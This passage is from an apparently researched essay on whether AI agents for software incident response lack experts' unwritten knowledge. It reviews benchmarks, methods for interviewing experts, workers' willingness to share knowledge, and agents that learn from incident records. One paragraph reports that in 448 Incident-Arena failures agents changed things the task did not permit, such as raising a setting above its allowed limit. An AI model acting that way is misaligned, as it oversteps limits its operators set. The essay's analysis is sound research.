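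The second task comes from a real incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity did not match the central registry, and users lost access to data. The strongest agents restored access but left in place a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one of 54 checks on this marker passed. A better model hardly helped, since the combinations with the highest and lowest overall averages both scored 50% on the task.

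We would expect this pattern if the agents lacked unwritten knowledge. Gao and colleagues learned from practitioners that an incident isn't finished until someone closes it, and an agent could presumably learn that from one sentence. But if the instructions already contained that sentence, the agents failed through carelessness rather than missing knowledge.

Missing knowledge may also explain some failures in Incident-Arena. In 448 failures, the agent changed something the task didn't permit, such as raising a setting above its allowed limit. Agents couldn't see the checks, so in some of these cases they may have broken a rule that nobody had told them about.

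SRE-Marathon includes one comparison that comes close to adding human expertise. Keep-agent and RAG use the same prompt and telemetry retrieval, but Keep-agent also has rules that the researchers wrote for grouping alerts. With these rules, the score rose from 23.5 to 41.3 for Kimi and from 8.2 to 31.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The share of faults repaired rose only from zero to 1.7%. The rules are very simple and mostly group alerts about the same component, so they contain little of what a veteran knows.

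The agents may lack skill at recognizing problems more than they lack written knowledge. In one SREGym problem, disk reads failed intermittently. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk's error records. Yet Sonnet 4.6, which both agents used, scores 90.4% on a test of operations skills published by Rootly, a company that sells incident management software. The model could probably have given the steps for checking a disk but failed to recognize that they were needed.

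Fu and colleagues also cite the DBA-Bench benchmark, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. The administrators presumably hadn't spent years running the test databases, so their advantage probably came from general skill rather than knowledge of those particular databases. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

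Time and the strength of the model account for the largest differences in these tests. The open incident marker is the clearest sign of missing unwritten knowledge, but it concerns only one task. A lack of recognition skill could explain many of the poor actions, but none of the benchmarks distinguishes its effects from those of a weak model.

### Test applications have no past

The benchmarks may understate the importance of unwritten and group knowledge because they contain little of it. A sample shop has no ten-year history, no customers and no absent colleague who remembers why someone turned off a safety feature. The designers usually add the faults themselves and make sure the agent can find and repair them with its tools.

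Tian and colleagues also include a faulty code or configuration change only if it has visible effects, such as at least four server errors a minute or a restart. This makes scoring reliable, but it excludes quiet failures, such as a payroll system that miscalculates everyone's overtime without producing an error. An accountant might notice that the total looks wrong long before any alert fires.

An agent that scores high may therefore still need tacit knowledge in a real company, and one that scores low might succeed with another hour or a better model, without any more tacit knowledge.

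Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by what each kind of test can show. Tests with artificial faults can compare the accuracy of different methods, but can't show how well they work on failures that arise naturally. Replaying real incidents is more realistic, although the researchers already know how each one ended. Only a controlled comparison in production can show whether an agent improves recovery.

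### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A company could test for missing knowledge by running the same agent on the same real incidents with and without what its experts know. The model, tools, time limit and telemetry would stay the same. The agent would investigate each incident under four conditions:

1. It has the company's existing runbooks and records.
2. It also has notes from interviews with experienced engineers.
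3. Instead of those notes, it has the same amount of ordinary technical documentation.
4. It has only the existing records, but can put questions to an engineer who knows the system and didn't work on the incident.

The documentation in the third condition is a control, since extra text can help or distract an agent whatever it contains. The interviews would have to happen before the incidents, or the engineers could unintentionally put the answers in their notes. Experienced engineers who hadn't seen the incidents should also diagnose them from the same telemetry, to provide a human score.

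If the agent did better with the experts' notes than with ordinary documentation, it had been missing unwritten knowledge. If the notes didn't help but the chance to ask questions did, the useful knowledge was probably something the experts hadn't thought to mention, or something that depended on the situation. If neither helped and the engineers still did much better, the agent most likely lacks recognition skill. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model and a longer time limit would show whether either could make up for the missing knowledge.

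The company should also separate incidents that the notes describe from those they don't. Palcuie expects his note about the broken cache to help with that fault but not with others like it, and comparing the two groups would test that.

Suppose the experts' notes turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 20% of incidents, and a right one into a wrong one in 10%. The experiment would need about 230 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could collect that many, but a small one might need years to do so.

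Old incidents can be used to test an agent's diagnosis but not its repairs, because the recorded system can't respond to what the agent does. To test repairs, the company could assign new incidents at random to an agent with the notes or one without them, with an engineer approving each action. It would compare how long customers were affected, how much damage the repairs did and how often the engineer had to stop the agent. The company would need to analyze the engineer's corrections separately, since they could hide the mistakes that the notes should prevent.

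## Can experts put what they know into words?

An experiment with experts' notes can test only what the experts wrote down. An agent could read every page and still lack whatever the engineers left out. Psychologists have good reasons to expect large gaps in such notes, and they have developed ways of questioning experts that fill some of them.

### What people leave out

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment they review, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had chosen freely to do so moved towards the view in the essay. When the experimenters asked these people what they had believed a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

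People answer readily when asked why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson argue that they name whatever cause seems plausible, and are right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. An engineer who says she suspected a release because it went out five minutes before the trouble is therefore probably right. But an engineer who reacted to a slight mismatch between two graphs may also name the release, because engineers usually give that reason.

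Critics replied that some of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests and that people do have some access to their own reasoning. They wanted researchers to study when people describe it accurately. Timing seems to matter. Psychologists who compared accounts given during a task with accounts given afterwards found substantial forgetting and fabrication in the later ones, and interviews about incidents nearly always take place after the incident.

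Medical researchers have measured how much experts omit when they teach. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy to junior doctors. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision, then questioned each surgeon closely about the film. They used the answers to make a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of critical decisions.

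| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained well enough to follow | Decisions described |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation, in which the steps of a skill merge with practice and the expert stops being aware of them.

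*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test with an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. While teaching it, three experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, they described an average of 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after interviewers used special techniques to prompt them. On average, prompting recovered 11 of the 26 steps missing from their unprompted descriptions.

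The percentages are rough because each study had only three experts. They may understate the problem, since both checklists came from interviews with experts and so contain only steps that some expert managed to describe. They may also overstate it for software responders, who work mostly with text and graphs, whereas some of a surgeon's skill is manual. Even if the figures don't apply to engineers, a runbook that lists commands without the reasons for choosing them would have the same fault as these lessons.

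### The bottleneck in the expert systems of the 1980s

Companies ran into this problem when they built expert systems, programs that reached conclusions by applying if-then rules obtained from specialists. Obtaining the rules was so slow that it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the usual procedure for eliciting expert knowledge. Developers chose experts, questioned them, encoded the answers, looked for gaps and contradictions, and returned with more questions. The best experts were often too busy, so developers got their juniors instead. People who disliked talking about their work tended to drop out, even when they were the most skilled. Experts were sometimes unwilling to contradict one another, which hid the differences between them.

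The rules also didn't cover enough. Klein and MacGregor point out that most cases a doctor sees are routine, and that expertise matters most for the rare cases at the edge of a field, where textbook rules fail. Incidents are similar. A rule for restarting a service that has run out of memory is easy to obtain, but it doesn't help much with a failure nobody has seen before.

XCON, a successful system that Digital Equipment used to configure customers' computer orders, grew to thousands of rules, which staff had to keep revising as the company's products changed. Interviewing experts also takes a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues say a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise.

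Language models remove part of the bottleneck. *BC Protocol* (2026) notes that the older methods aimed at precise formal rules, whereas a language model needs reasoning in ordinary language. An engineer can say "I'd normally suspect the release, but the errors weren't spreading", and nobody has to turn this into code. But the engineer still has to put the reasoning into words, and the surgeons left things out at that stage.

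### How the critical decision method works

The critical decision method is an interview technique designed for knowledge that experts don't volunteer. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, it grew out of his work with fire commanders. It starts from something that happened, because people who describe their work in general tend to recite the official procedure. The interviewer goes over the same incident several times, in more detail each time:

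1. Choose a real, unusual incident in which the expert's experience made a difference.
2. Let the expert tell the whole story, then build a timeline of what happened and what the expert noticed and thought at each moment.
3. Find the decision points, where the expert could have acted differently or began to see the situation differently.
4. Probe each decision point. What did you see or hear? What were you trying to achieve? Did it remind you of anything? What else did you consider?
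5. Ask what a novice would have missed, and what the expert would have done if some fact had been different.

An older method, the critical incident technique, shares much of this, including the timeline, which appears in *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US health research agency AHRQ. According to *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024), the older technique is used to describe what people did, whereas the critical decision method uses the incident to find out how they were thinking.

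An invented incident shows what the extra questions add. At 4:10 p.m. on a Friday, the service that sends a payroll company's files to the bank slows down. A new version went live 15 minutes ago, and a colleague is about to roll it back. Priya, who has worked there for nine years, tells him to wait. She pauses the program that sends the files, finds that the connection to the bank has stalled, and has it working again by 4:30.

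An ordinary interviewer asks how she solved the problem. "The release looked like the cause, but something felt wrong," she says, "so I checked the bank connection." The runbook gets a new instruction to check the bank connection if payroll files are slow. The instruction is correct, but her colleague would still have rolled back the release before checking the connection.

An interviewer using the critical decision method stops at the moment when Priya said "wait".

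| Question | Priya's answer | What an agent could use |
|---|---|---|
| What were you looking at? | The number of waiting files. It was rising in jumps of 500, and the error rate was flat. | Two cues, in two different graphs |
| What did that tell you? | The bank confirms files in batches of 500. The jumps meant the confirmations had stopped. | The reason the cue matters |
| Did it remind you of anything? | Two years ago the bank changed a security certificate, and the graph looked like that. | A past case to look up |
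| What were you trying to achieve? | Get everything in by 5:00, and pay nobody twice. | Two goals that can conflict |
| Why not roll back? | A rollback restarts the sender, and it sends every unconfirmed file again. | A danger that the graphs don't show |
| What would a new engineer have missed? | After a rollback the queue empties, so they'd think they had fixed it. | A false sign of recovery |
| What if the errors had been climbing? | Then I'd have believed it was the release. I'd still have paused the sender first. | The limits of the rule |

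Priya could have stated nearly all of this in a sentence, so it was unwritten knowledge. The exception is her first answer, because she noticed the jumps before she could say why they bothered her. An interviewer who accepted "something felt wrong" would not have learned about them.

Her answers could still be wrong, because she may have worked out the meaning of the jumps later and now believe she knew it at 4:10. Software companies can check this more easily than fire services can. Stored telemetry will show whether the queue rose in jumps, and the dashboard's logs will show whether she had that graph open. Allspaw used such records at Etsy to prompt engineers' memories, and companies can also use them to test what engineers say. The company can also search old incidents for the pattern and count how often it meant a stalled bank connection.

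### Evidence that the probes bring out something new

The best-known test of the method comes from intensive care for newborns. Premature babies can die of an infection within hours, and experienced nurses sometimes recognise one before the laboratory results arrive. When asked how, they tended to credit intuition. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, in *Critical Decision Method* (1993), interviewed 17 of these nurses about particular babies. The nurses had used 70 cues, 25 of which were not in the medical and nursing literature that the researchers checked. Some were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

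These cues were therefore new to the literature, even though the nurses had been acting on them for years. This is good evidence that people can put part of their recognition skill into words when asked in the right way. The evidence that each cue works is weaker, because the nurses' stories are about babies who turned out to be ill, and we can't tell from them how often a healthy baby is just as pale or still. A hospital would have to record the cues for every baby to find out, just as Priya's company would have to count the harmless jumps.

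In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine specialists video clips of bypass operations to help them recall and explain the thinking behind each stage. The interviews produced 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. Runbooks tend to lack this kind of list of pitfalls. An engineering team could run similar interviews using a replay of the dashboards from an old outage.

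Researchers have also applied the method to programmers who are expert at debugging complex systems, in *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted such interviews for 102 anaesthetists who had just worked through simulated emergencies, although the usual objection to the method is that it works only on a small scale. They had trouble keeping the interviews consistent across a large and scattered team of interviewers.

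### When the researcher does the job

Interviews depend on the expert having time to talk and the interviewer knowing what to ask. *An Anthropological Approach to Studying CSIRTs* (Sundaramurthy, McHugh and colleagues, 2014) describes security analysts on computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), where neither condition held. The analysts had difficulty explaining how they worked and little reason to trust academics who turned up with questionnaires.

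The researchers borrowed a solution from anthropology. Computer science students with some fieldwork training joined a university's security team as analysts and kept notes on what they did. They found that much of the work was tracing a suspicious network address to a particular machine and its user, which meant searching several sets of logs by hand. The students wrote a tool to do the search. Once the other analysts saw that it saved them time, they began to bring the students harder problems.

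The students learned things that nobody would have thought worth mentioning, such as which log to open next and whom to ask when the logs conflicted. This is partly group knowledge, and they acquired it the way Collins said people must, by living among those who have it. However, the study did not compare fieldwork with interviews, and the address tool automated a tedious procedure more than an expert judgement. Fieldwork also takes months. As a quicker alternative, a company that already has new engineers might ask each of them to write down every surprise in their first weeks on call, before the surprises start to seem obvious.

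### Which intuitions are worth capturing?

A method that draws out intuitions will also draw out bad ones. Daniel Kahneman, known for research on errors of judgement, and Klein, known for studying experts with good intuitions, tried to find out where they disagreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing largely meet these conditions, but picking individual stocks does not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people feel confident in both kinds of environment.

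Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who believed he could detect typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. A responder who restarts a service at the first sign of trouble may also draw the wrong conclusion, because many brief faults clear by themselves and the restart appears to work nearly every time.

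Incident response meets the two conditions for some judgements and not for others.

| Judgement | Do the cues stay reliable? | What feedback does the responder get? |
|---|---|---|
| Which component is unhealthy | Mostly, for common faults such as full disks and bad releases | Clear, within minutes |
| Whether a repair has worked | Fairly | Quick, but the fault may return later |
| What caused the incident | Less so, because the system keeps changing | Days later, in a postmortem that may be wrong |
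| Whether to wake somebody | Depends on the people | One-sided: a needless call is obvious, a missing one often isn't |
| How much harm the business will suffer | Weakly | Months later, if ever |

The top two rows are the most promising for an interviewer, and the least promising is the bottom row, which covers the decisions where an expert's mistake could do the most harm. GitHub's engineers never learned what would have happened if they had switched back early, so even a veteran of several such outages has had little chance to correct a wrong instinct. For these decisions, it makes more sense to ask experts for facts, such as the bank's deadline, than for their instincts about what to do.

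Software engineers also get limited practice. Fire commanders went to fires for decades, whereas a software engineer may be on call one week in six and see only a few severe outages a year. By the time an engineer has learned what a certain graph means, the team may have replaced the service that produced it. XCON's rules went stale for the same reason. Cues elicited from experts therefore need a date and an owner.

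### Can a language model do the interviewing?

If one hour of expertise takes an analyst 30 hours to capture, few companies will interview all their engineers. Language models could greatly reduce that time. They can conduct an interview at any hour, transcribe it, and turn the answers into a draft playbook the same day. *Expert Mind* (2026), a design for preserving knowledge in the energy industry, combines thinking aloud with structured interviews and stores the results where a model can retrieve them.

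Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, built a system that turns what people know about their work into instructions for an agent. Each participant considered a realistic problem from their own line of work, such as a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the participant could approve, and wrote down what they would do and why. Two simulated colleagues, both played by a small OpenAI model, then asked for advice and the reasons behind it. The model turned all of the participant's responses into a list of facts, procedures and conditions for the agent to follow. Participants could correct the list but generally changed little.

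They may have made few corrections because the model understood them well, or because they checked the list for errors but not for omissions, which the studies of surgeons suggest are the bigger problem. Song and colleagues studied willingness to share, so they didn't test whether an agent performed better with the lists.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested a guide based on interviews with experts in mathematics tutoring. Earlier researchers had asked four expert teachers how they respond to a pupil's mistake and condensed the answers into three steps. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 320 short conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write its own guide. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then replied to pupils' mistakes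 using one of the two guides or no guide.

Novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was 0.43 with the guide from the interviews and disappeared with the guide from the conversations. The model had apparently found something in the experts' behaviour that had not come up in the interviews.

Novices with the model's guide wrote more caring replies than those with the interview guide, but the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview guide listed encouragement as only one of ten possible strategies. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, with human tutors rating a sample of the replies as a check. Kinder replies to children are an improvement, but writing one is very different from making a correct diagnosis.

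GPT-4o wrote a third guide without seeing any conversations, and novices who used it did about as well as those with the interview guide (a gap of 0.48). So interviews with four experts added nothing measurable to the teaching advice a general model could already write. A model can learn how to correct pupils from the great deal that teachers have published, but nobody has published anything about Priya's bank connection. For incident response, this suggests using the interviews to learn about the company's own systems and leaving general troubleshooting to the model.

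An automated interviewer could also ask its questions within minutes of the repair, while the engineer still remembers which graph looked wrong. An engineer who was woken by the incident will want to go back to sleep, so three questions about one decision point would probably get better answers than a full interview.

### Will engineers want to share what they know?

People may be able to explain something and choose not to, and engineers now have a new reason to hold back.

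In Song and colleagues' study, 61 professionals in sales, marketing, human resources and management decided whether their employer could reuse the knowledge they had just supplied. Of the 31 who were told that human colleagues would use it, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 who were told that AI systems would use it. Most people agreed in both groups, but the refusal rate was 23% for AI use and 3% for human use. With so few participants, the true size of the difference is uncertain.

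The two groups also gave different reasons. People in the AI group more strongly expected sharing to reduce the influence their expertise gave them (4.1 against 3.1 on a 7-point scale). They also expected to have less say in how others would interpret what they shared. Five of them said they feared being replaced, compared with one person in the other group. One wanted a guarantee that the system would not "take my info & thoughts and replace me".

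Credit whenever somebody reused their knowledge increased participants' willingness to share it more for AI than for human colleagues (6.1 against 5.0), although some preferred to stay anonymous. The right to correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution also increased willingness more for AI (6.0 against 5.3). Promises not to replace workers or to use the material in performance reviews were popular in both groups.

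None of the participants was a software engineer, and they were paid $10 to work on an invented problem. At work, refusing to share knowledge or asking for credit could annoy a manager. Unlike salespeople, on-call engineers also have an incentive to share, because an agent that can handle a fault at 3 a.m. may let them sleep through it.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 American workers. Over 80% said they had expertise in areas such as dealing with clients or managing projects that went beyond their employer's documents. In a later version with 971 participants, summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work. Of that half, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey answers,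 compared with 25% of the other half, who watched a similar video without that information.

Cullen and colleagues regard this as rational. In their model, whatever workers reveal improves an AI system that later weakens their bargaining position, so they hold something back, and both the work and the AI suffer. The remedy workers liked best was the right to sell their own data. But if two engineers both understand the old billing system, the company needs only one of them to explain it, so each will undercut the other until the price is close to nothing. Cullen and colleagues conclude that workers would do better to bargain as a group. In the model, such a group has no internal conflicts, but the basic point fits on-call teams well because their members know many of the same things.

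It is also hard to give engineers control over the knowledge they contribute. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces a single correction that an employee makes to an AI system's answer. The correction enters a log, then a set of approved examples, then a model's training data, and finally the model's successor. An employer can delete a playbook entry when its author asks, but no reliable method exists for removing one person's knowledge from a model's weights. A company that wants to promise engineers the right to withdraw their knowledge should therefore keep it in files that the agent reads, and record who wrote what.

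Experts may soon find it impractical to withhold what they know anyway. Ekelhart and colleagues note that people who work through an AI assistant teach it whenever they correct it, so they can withhold their expertise only if they stop using the tool. Meta has gone further by recording employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents. These recordings show which graph an engineer opened, but not what she was looking for in it. Engineers who resent being recorded may refuse to explain what they were doing, and the recordings are of little use without those explanations.

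### How much can elicitation reach?

People can state unwritten knowledge almost by definition. They haven't because nobody has asked about the right moment, or because they would rather not say. Priya, for example, could always have explained why a rollback was dangerous. A company that asks its responders about its ten worst incidents of the past two years would probably collect much of this knowledge, and could keep it current by asking a few questions after each new incident. It won't collect everything, because the experts can't predict which of a thousand facts will matter in the next outage.

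Interviews can uncover the cues experts use to recognise a problem, but not the skill of judging them. The nurses could say that a baby's colour had changed, but a newcomer can't learn from a list of 70 cues how pale is too pale, or what to conclude when the cues conflict. An agent is better placed than a newcomer when a cue can be measured, as the jumps of 500 can, but worse placed when the expert's answer is "you'd know it if you saw it". Written cues also tend to cover one fault each, as Palcuie's note about the broken cache does. Asking the expert what else could have produced the same graph might yield something more general, but whether an agent would apply it to a new fault is untested.

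Group knowledge is the hardest to obtain from an interview, because each person has only part of it and may not realize this. Interviewing several people about the same incident and comparing their timelines can show how their knowledge fits together, as it did when Allspaw reconstructed the Etsy outage. It can reveal, for example, that everybody waited for one engineer's opinion before acting. Some habits are visible only to somebody who works in the team, and they change when a member leaves, so a written description of how a team cooperates may become misleading within a few months.

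## Can agents learn from incident records and from watching responders?

Interviews take experts' time, and some experts prefer not to share what they know. But large companies already have thousands of tickets, chat logs and postmortems that describe how their engineers handled past incidents. If agents could learn from these records, companies would need far fewer interviews.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta agent of the same name that learns partly in this way. The agent investigates failures in the infrastructure behind Meta's rankings and recommendations, and has helped with several thousand incidents, several hundred of them severe. It only advises responders, who decide on every mitigation. Meta teaches it by changing the written knowledge that its underlying model reads, not the model itself.

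### How Diviner reuses past incidents

Meta had a recurring problem in which servers running its AI models would suddenly reject requests and their processes would repeatedly die. The cause might be a failure in another service, test traffic, a change to software or settings, or requests in a format the server couldn't handle. Responders couldn't assume that a new incident had the same cause as an earlier one, but they could reuse the earlier checks, because the useful checks stayed much the same even when the cause and the affected service differed.

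Diviner's design follows from this. It has four stages, which Ghosh and colleagues call encode, execute, evaluate and adapt.

In the encode stage, software condenses each reviewed incident into a short summary called a failure signature, which records the context, symptoms, cause, mitigation, and the evidence that distinguished this cause from others. The software indexes symptoms separately from causes, so an agent that knows only the symptoms can find past incidents that looked similar, even if their causes differed.

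The engineers who own each service add the procedures as skills and workflows. A skill explains how to carry out one check, how to read the result and what to do if the check itself fails. A workflow links skills into a strategy for a class of incidents. It sets out where to begin, which causes to test against each other and which findings justify abandoning a line of inquiry. For rejected requests, Diviner might load a workflow for servers that run models and a skill for checking the format of the requests.

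In Diviner's execute stage, a lead agent chooses a workflow, looks up similar incidents and divides the questions among worker agents. Each worker gets one question, one skill and the tools it needs. The lead agent keeps a list of hypotheses and marks each as supported, refuted or unresolved, with links to the evidence. A past incident can suggest a hypothesis, but only evidence from the current incident can support it. Before Diviner reports a conclusion, another agent checks it against this evidence.

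Diviner also has a rule that a failed query is not evidence of absence. Suppose a worker searches another service's logs for errors between 2:00 and 2:10. If the search runs properly and finds none, this counts against a fault in that service during those ten minutes. If the search times out, or the worker lacks permission to read the logs, the worker also finds no errors, but this shows nothing about the service. Diviner's software labels the two outcomes differently and doesn't allow a failed search to support or refute anything.

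A careful engineer would follow the same rule, probably without thinking about it. Because the rule can be stated exactly, Meta could build it into the software instead of relying on the model to follow it. The agent can still search the wrong ten-minute window or misread a valid result.

In the evaluate stage, which begins after mitigation, a separate model compares the agent's trajectory, a time-ordered record of its observations, hypotheses and actions, with the cause that responders eventually agreed on. It gives three scores: whether the agent found the exact cause, whether it at least pointed the search in a useful direction, and how well the evidence supported its claims. An agent that guesses the cause correctly can therefore still get a low evidence score. Two experts scored a sample of incidents to check the model's scores, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often the two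 sets of scores agreed.

In the adapt stage, Diviner looks for recurring failures and proposes the smallest change that might prevent them, such as an extra check in a skill or a new order for the steps in a workflow. Software then replays old incidents with and without the change, using saved tool responses. If the change helps and does no harm elsewhere, the engineer who owns the skill or workflow decides whether to accept it.

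In more than 100 rounds, this process proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them after passing the replay. Skills scored 20–40% higher after an update, but there were few later incidents and their mix may have changed. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't establish that the updates improve future investigations.

### What Diviner's results show about expert knowledge

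Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the incidents that Meta scored and gave a useful direction in 60%. Meta scored only incidents with a reliable account of the cause and a complete enough trajectory, so the figures exclude incidents that nobody could explain. The evaluation also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the experts' skills and workflows made any difference.

Diviner found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network incidents, but in only 25% of those caused by product experiments. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to missing data. For example, the agent needs a history of when an experiment reached which users to identify it as the cause, and an experienced responder would presumably struggle without that history too.

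Mitigation times give more direct evidence about expert knowledge. In areas where experts had written skills and workflows, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter for incidents with Diviner's help, compared with 0 to 10% shorter in other areas. We would expect this if the experts' knowledge mattered, but the comparison is observational. Teams that write skills may also have better monitoring, more staff or incidents that are easier to fix.

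Meta also ran a controlled test, giving the same past incidents to Claude alone and to Claude inside Diviner. Diviner raised the average score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), to 30%, and cut the average running time by 52%. The changes in the scores for direction and evidence were small enough to be due to chance.

Both versions received the same cases, so differences in staffing or in the mix of incidents can't explain this result. But Diviner added the experts' skills, the past incidents, the worker agents and the rules about evidence all at once, so the gain might have come mostly from dividing the work among several agents. Meta could test this by running Diviner with only the experts' skills switched off.

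The 52% reduction in mitigation time is also weak evidence about whether agents can learn from incident records. The areas with that reduction were the ones where experts had written procedures. If the procedures caused the difference, the result supports asking experts what they know at least as much as it supports mining old tickets.

Other companies are also writing skills for agents, but with weaker evidence that the skills help. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 skills at Yahoo. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, but nobody measured the time. The paper also cites conflicting studies of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. These files cut the agents' running time by 28% in one study but reduced the share of tasks the agents completed in another.

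### Raw records can mislead an agent

Li and colleagues, whose self-defining operator resolved recurring faults faster by keeping notes, also tested the seemingly simpler approach of giving an agent all the old records and letting it find what it needs. They gave Claude Code the same sequence of 200 artificial incidents under four conditions.

| What the agent could consult | Incidents both diagnosed and repaired |
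|---|---:|
| Nothing from earlier incidents | 62.7% |
| The five past incidents with the most similar summaries | 59.4% |
| Any past incidents that the agent chose to read | 31.8% |
| Playbooks that the agent wrote after each incident | 65.4% |

The agent that could read freely from its full history solved half as many incidents as the agent with no memory. The past records led it to fixate. Once an old incident looked relevant, the agent tended to pursue the same cause even when later evidence pointed to a different one. It also spent more time reading as the records piled up.

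The playbooks did better, probably because they left out most of the detail. Each one explains how to recognise and repair a fault, with placeholders instead of the names of particular services. The agent also writes detectors, small programs that check the system for a known condition, such as a service that refers to a missing settings file. When a detector finds the condition, it points the agent to the playbook for that condition, but the agent still has to confirm that the playbook applies.

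Microsoft's SuperDRI, a troubleshooting agent for cloud databases, learns from the tickets of more than 1,300 incidents, which contain engineers' notes, queries and results. Software turns these tickets into a graph with more than 10,000 nodes, most of which represent a problem or an action. The links show which problems cause others, which actions resolve them, and which actions usually follow others. During an incident, the agent finds the part of the graph that resembles the current incident, runs the suggested queries and uses the results to choose its next step. If nothing fits, it tries another part of the graph. Engineers can correct the graph, and the next investigation uses the correction.

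Zhu and colleagues report that SuperDRI reached mitigation in more than 90% of 61 incidents it hadn't learned from. The agent's queries are read-only, so this is probably not a rate of successful repairs. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a closely related system, defines "mitigation reach" as finishing an investigation with a conclusion instead of stopping early. If the SuperDRI figure uses the same definition, an agent could score well with wrong conclusions.

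GraphMind's comparison with an agent that read summaries of similar past incidents is more informative. On 93 new incidents, 3.8% of GraphMind's conclusions had no support in the evidence it had collected, compared with 22.7% for the other agent. Two experts who didn't know which system was which also reviewed 19 incidents, and gave GraphMind an average of 4.95 out of 5 and the other agent 3.68. Both agents learned from responders' records, so how software organises those records seems to matter a great deal.

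Engineers were less impressed when they used GraphMind during real incidents. Experts rated 62 of their conversations with it an average of 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness. GraphMind found a definite root cause in 26% of these conversations and produced useful evidence in another 71%.

### Memory helps most with faults the agent has seen before

Li and colleagues also tested how much memory helps with new faults. They let their agent build playbooks from 50 incidents, then tested it on 60 more. Half repeated a known type of fault in a different place, and half involved types that were new to the agent.

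On the familiar faults, the typical incident took 282 seconds with the playbooks and 584 seconds without them. But the agent fully solved 60% of these incidents with playbooks and 63.3% without, a difference of one incident. On the new faults, it solved 56.7% either way. The detectors wrongly suggested a playbook in nine of the 30 new cases, and the agent checked and rejected it each time. The playbooks therefore made the agent faster on familiar faults but did not improve its diagnoses.

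Reports from companies fit this pattern. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes an agent that processed 10,492 incidents at the computer maker Lenovo in 53 days. About 70% were routine, such as full disks, and the agent diagnosed 97% of those correctly. Its accuracy rose as it handled more incidents, especially on recurring patterns. When GraphMind failed during real incidents, the most common reason (45% of cases) was that its graph didn't yet include a newly launched service or a rare failure.

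In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) tested whether an agent could help people fill such gaps. They followed a team of eight on-call engineers at Amazon through 232 tickets over 17 weeks. When a ticket arrived, the agent searched the runbook and posted advice, usually within about 36 seconds. From the ninth week, after the engineers resolved each ticket, the agent also compared its first advice with what they had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook and suggested an edit.

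The study found no clear effect on how long tickets stayed open. The weekly average for tickets from automatic alarms ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days. These tickets stayed open for an average of 4.2 days over the first eight weeks and 4.7 days over the remaining nine. D'Antonio and Xie see a downward trend, but their weekly figures don't support one across the whole study. The agent was also active on every ticket from the beginning, so the study had no tickets without it for comparison.

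The suggestions didn't lead to more updates either. Engineers made 28 changes to the runbook in the first part of the study and 21 in the second, although the number of tickets had doubled. The runbook grew by a third over the 17 weeks, but it did not become more specific on the study's measure, which scores how concentrated words are in particular documents. The measure is crude, since it scored the common word "data" thousands of times higher than the name of a single database column, even though the column name is more specific.

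In one incident, a faulty internal library caused a kind of failure that nobody on the team had seen. The agent found a runbook page on "dependency issues", which didn't help. The engineer on call solved the problem by what D'Antonio and Xie call intuition, then wrote a new page about it. The agent can read that page the next time the library fails, but it won't learn from it how the engineer found a cause that no page described.

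### Training a model on investigations

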